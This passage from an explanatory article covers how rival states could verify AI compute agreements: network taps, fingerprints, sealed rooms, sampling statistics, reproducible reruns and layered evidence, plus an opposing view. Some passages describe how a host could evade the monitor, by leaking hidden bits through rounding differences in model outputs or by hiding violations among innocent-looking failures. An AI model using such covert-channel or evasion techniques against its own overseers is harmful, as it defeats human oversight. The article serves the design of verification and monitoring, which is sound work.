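The monitor can learn nothing about the data from a fingerprint alone, so it must be able to ask for some of the original data. It sends the fingerprints it has chosen through a one-way link to a sealed room inside the host's data centre, and the host supplies the matching data. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one the host trusts, one the monitor trusts and one a third party trusts.

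Each cluster checks that the data match the fingerprints, reruns the computation and looks for breaches of the agreement. The clusters then compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if the verdicts match. If the host can't supply matching data, it has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the parties investigate. A dishonest cluster could leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

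Rerunning a large model requires powerful accelerators, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya would put a very simple trusted computer in charge of each accelerator. This computer would give the accelerator the inputs but withhold the answer the host had declared, so a rigged accelerator couldn't just copy it.

Most of these parts resemble something from the arms control cases:

| Part of the proposal | Closest precedent | Main difference |
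|---|---|---|
| Guarded servers with monitored exits | American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, checking containers big enough for a banned missile | Data can escape by radio or through power lines |
| Splitters that give both sides the same signal | Each side kept one of two identical recordings of a nuclear test | The copying never stops |
| The host's gateway | The anti-intrusiveness device at the test sites | The monitor can check that the gateway altered nothing |
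| Random numbers from both sides | Desmedt's "active warden" | The numbers go into network messages as well as cryptography |
| Three clusters that must agree | Simmons's three signing modules | The clusters run complex programs |
| Sealed room that releases a verdict | The information barrier at Los Alamos | The room's computers can run almost any program |

The precedents are strongest for the physical controls, which rivals have used on each other's territory, and much weaker for the sealed room. Cankaya cites two American information barriers, CIVET and TRIS, as models for the room, but each did one narrow job with simple hardware.

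### What a run of clean checks proves

The monitor can't rerun all of the host's work, so it reruns a random sample. As with sampling chips, if 1% of the work broke the rules, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a violation. If they find none, the monitor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the work broke the rules. After n clean checks, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n whatever the size of the data centre, so it is about 0.3% after 1,000 checks and 0.03% after 10,000.

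The rule holds only if the host commits to its records before it can know which ones the monitor will choose. The monitor must also choose from all the work, including any the host would prefer to hide, and recognise every violation it samples. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

Checking a small sample of requests can miss many forbidden ones when the total is large. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 processors answer 17 billion requests a day. Even if 10,000 checks find nothing forbidden, about 5 million forbidden requests could have gone unnoticed that day. A host that limited itself to 510,000 forbidden requests a day would have a 26% chance of being caught on any one day, but a 95% chance within ten days. Cankaya relies on this growing chance of detection to deter a state that wants its cheating to stay secret, because a single discovery would expose it.

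The rule also assumes that no check fails for an innocent reason. If a technical fault caused one check in 10,000 to fail, a monitor making 10,000 checks a day would get at least one false alarm on 63% of days. Accepting one failure as innocent raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and a host that knows the monitor dismisses failures can hide violations among them. Cankaya recognises both dangers and cites the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons as a warning against reading too much into ambiguous evidence. He wants an agreed investigation to determine whether a failure was a fault or a deliberate act, but has not worked out how it would do so.

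### Getting the same answer twice

A rerun is useful only if an honest computation gives the same result each time. Computers round their results, so the order they add numbers in can change the total. A machine that kept three digits would add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 to get 100 if it started with the 100, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

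If the auditors tolerate small differences, the host can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token, a word or part of a word in the model's output, could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. A data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 million bits a second, enough to transmit a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the host controls every answer, but it is far larger than the other leaks they consider. Faked hardware failures, for example, would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

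Cankaya would require the host to log everything that affects the rounding, and would use software to repeat the additions in the original order. He has demonstrated this on a small model with about four billion parameters, using a program he had not yet optimized.

Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. It would remove the need for a sealed room. In one published test, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one processor. At that speed, 100 processors could complete about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to check a useful sample. But current methods generally reveal the model's architecture and don't reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding, and proofs for a much larger model would take more computation.

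### What the design leaves open

Training a model is harder to monitor than running it for customers, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. The monitored perimeter might have to enclose the whole cluster, or the monitor would need to tap the internal cables. Those cables carry far more data, and engineers haven't established whether simple splitters work on the fastest ones under realistic conditions.

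The sealed room is a harder problem. The monitor's cluster would handle the host's model and customer data, and Cankaya thinks a leak of only a few bits could matter. He leaves open basic questions such as who would install the equipment, who would supply its power and whose device would feed in the instructions. Three clusters also protect the parties only if the clusters don't share a flaw, which will be hard to ensure when so few factories make advanced chips. As with a warhead detector, the host is unlikely to let the monitor take its own cluster home to examine once that cluster has held the host's secrets.

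The physical perimeter may leak as well. Cankaya thinks hidden radio or power-line signals can realistically be kept below about a thousand bits a second, but not eliminated. Leaking a trained model at that rate would take centuries, but a short answer from a secret computation could get out in seconds.

Nobody has built the complete system. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but not in buildings owned by a hostile state they are monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of their device at about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second. They expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports early tests of how fast ordinary computers and specialised network cards can calculate the fingerprints.

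Taps can't help with a data centre the monitor doesn't know about. A host with a hidden data centre could pass every check at its declared ones, and Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues include hidden data centres in a wider plan. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as the host described it, confirming that it followed the rules, finding undeclared work in known data centres, and finding undeclared data centres. They then propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four:

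| Layer | Main evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Needs much more secure chips, and perhaps the replacement of existing ones |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs new devices; the strongest version needs redesigned network hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Needs new methods of analysis, and sensors at many sites |
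| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Already in use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues don't estimate how many years the technical layers would take, but they expect that hosts could probably get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues' figure of five years of serious effort is one of the few estimates available, and it is a judgement about work that states have not yet funded on that scale.

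The layers that rely on people could be ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini named 1,254, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential informants. But a state could use a smaller, carefully vetted group, and it would need fewer people if AI systems did more of the research.

Several layers are better than one if they fail for different reasons. With three independent layers that each had an even chance of catching a violation, the host would escape detection one time in eight. But restricting a project to a few loyal staff would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheat will exploit whichever task the monitor does worst. More checks on declared work would add little if the host could hide a data centre.

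To find hidden data centres, they suggest tracking samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, and using intelligence and whistleblowers. Tracking would be easier for new chips than for the millions already sold. Cankaya's design could help a lot with the first three tasks but would need something like these methods for the fourth.

### Is arms control the wrong model?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any attempt at AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They call it a "category error" to treat AI like a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit. They argue that AI is a general capability built from chips, factories, electricity and talent. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find no change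 in the inventory. They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.

This is a good objection to an agreement that only counts chips. It is weaker against taps and reruns, because auditors who sampled the noon request would see the email itself. They would still have to decide whether it was fraudulent, and Cankaya accepts that some of these decisions would be matters of judgement. Arms control has also involved more than counting. The nuclear test rules involved measuring the power of an explosion, and the IAEA inspects civil nuclear material that a state could divert to weapons. Dodge and Hochberg reply that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme spread knowledge that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes.

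Their political argument is harder to answer. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and didn't act. A better verification system would give governments clearer evidence of violations but couldn't make them act on it.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise. They acknowledge that existing controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggling is a problem for verification as well as for export controls, since smuggled chips could fill an undeclared data centre.

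Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale AI development would be no worse than those states had managed with nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues later drew on that study for examples of what rivals have tolerated. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of making them easier to attack, and both accepted foreign inspectors under constant escort.

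Baker's 2023 conclusion depended on two preparations. Engineers had to develop secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and states had to set up at least a partial inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. Cankaya's design is an attempt at the first, but it exists mostly on paper. As for the second, no state appears to have given a rival's inspectors the right to enter its AI data centres.
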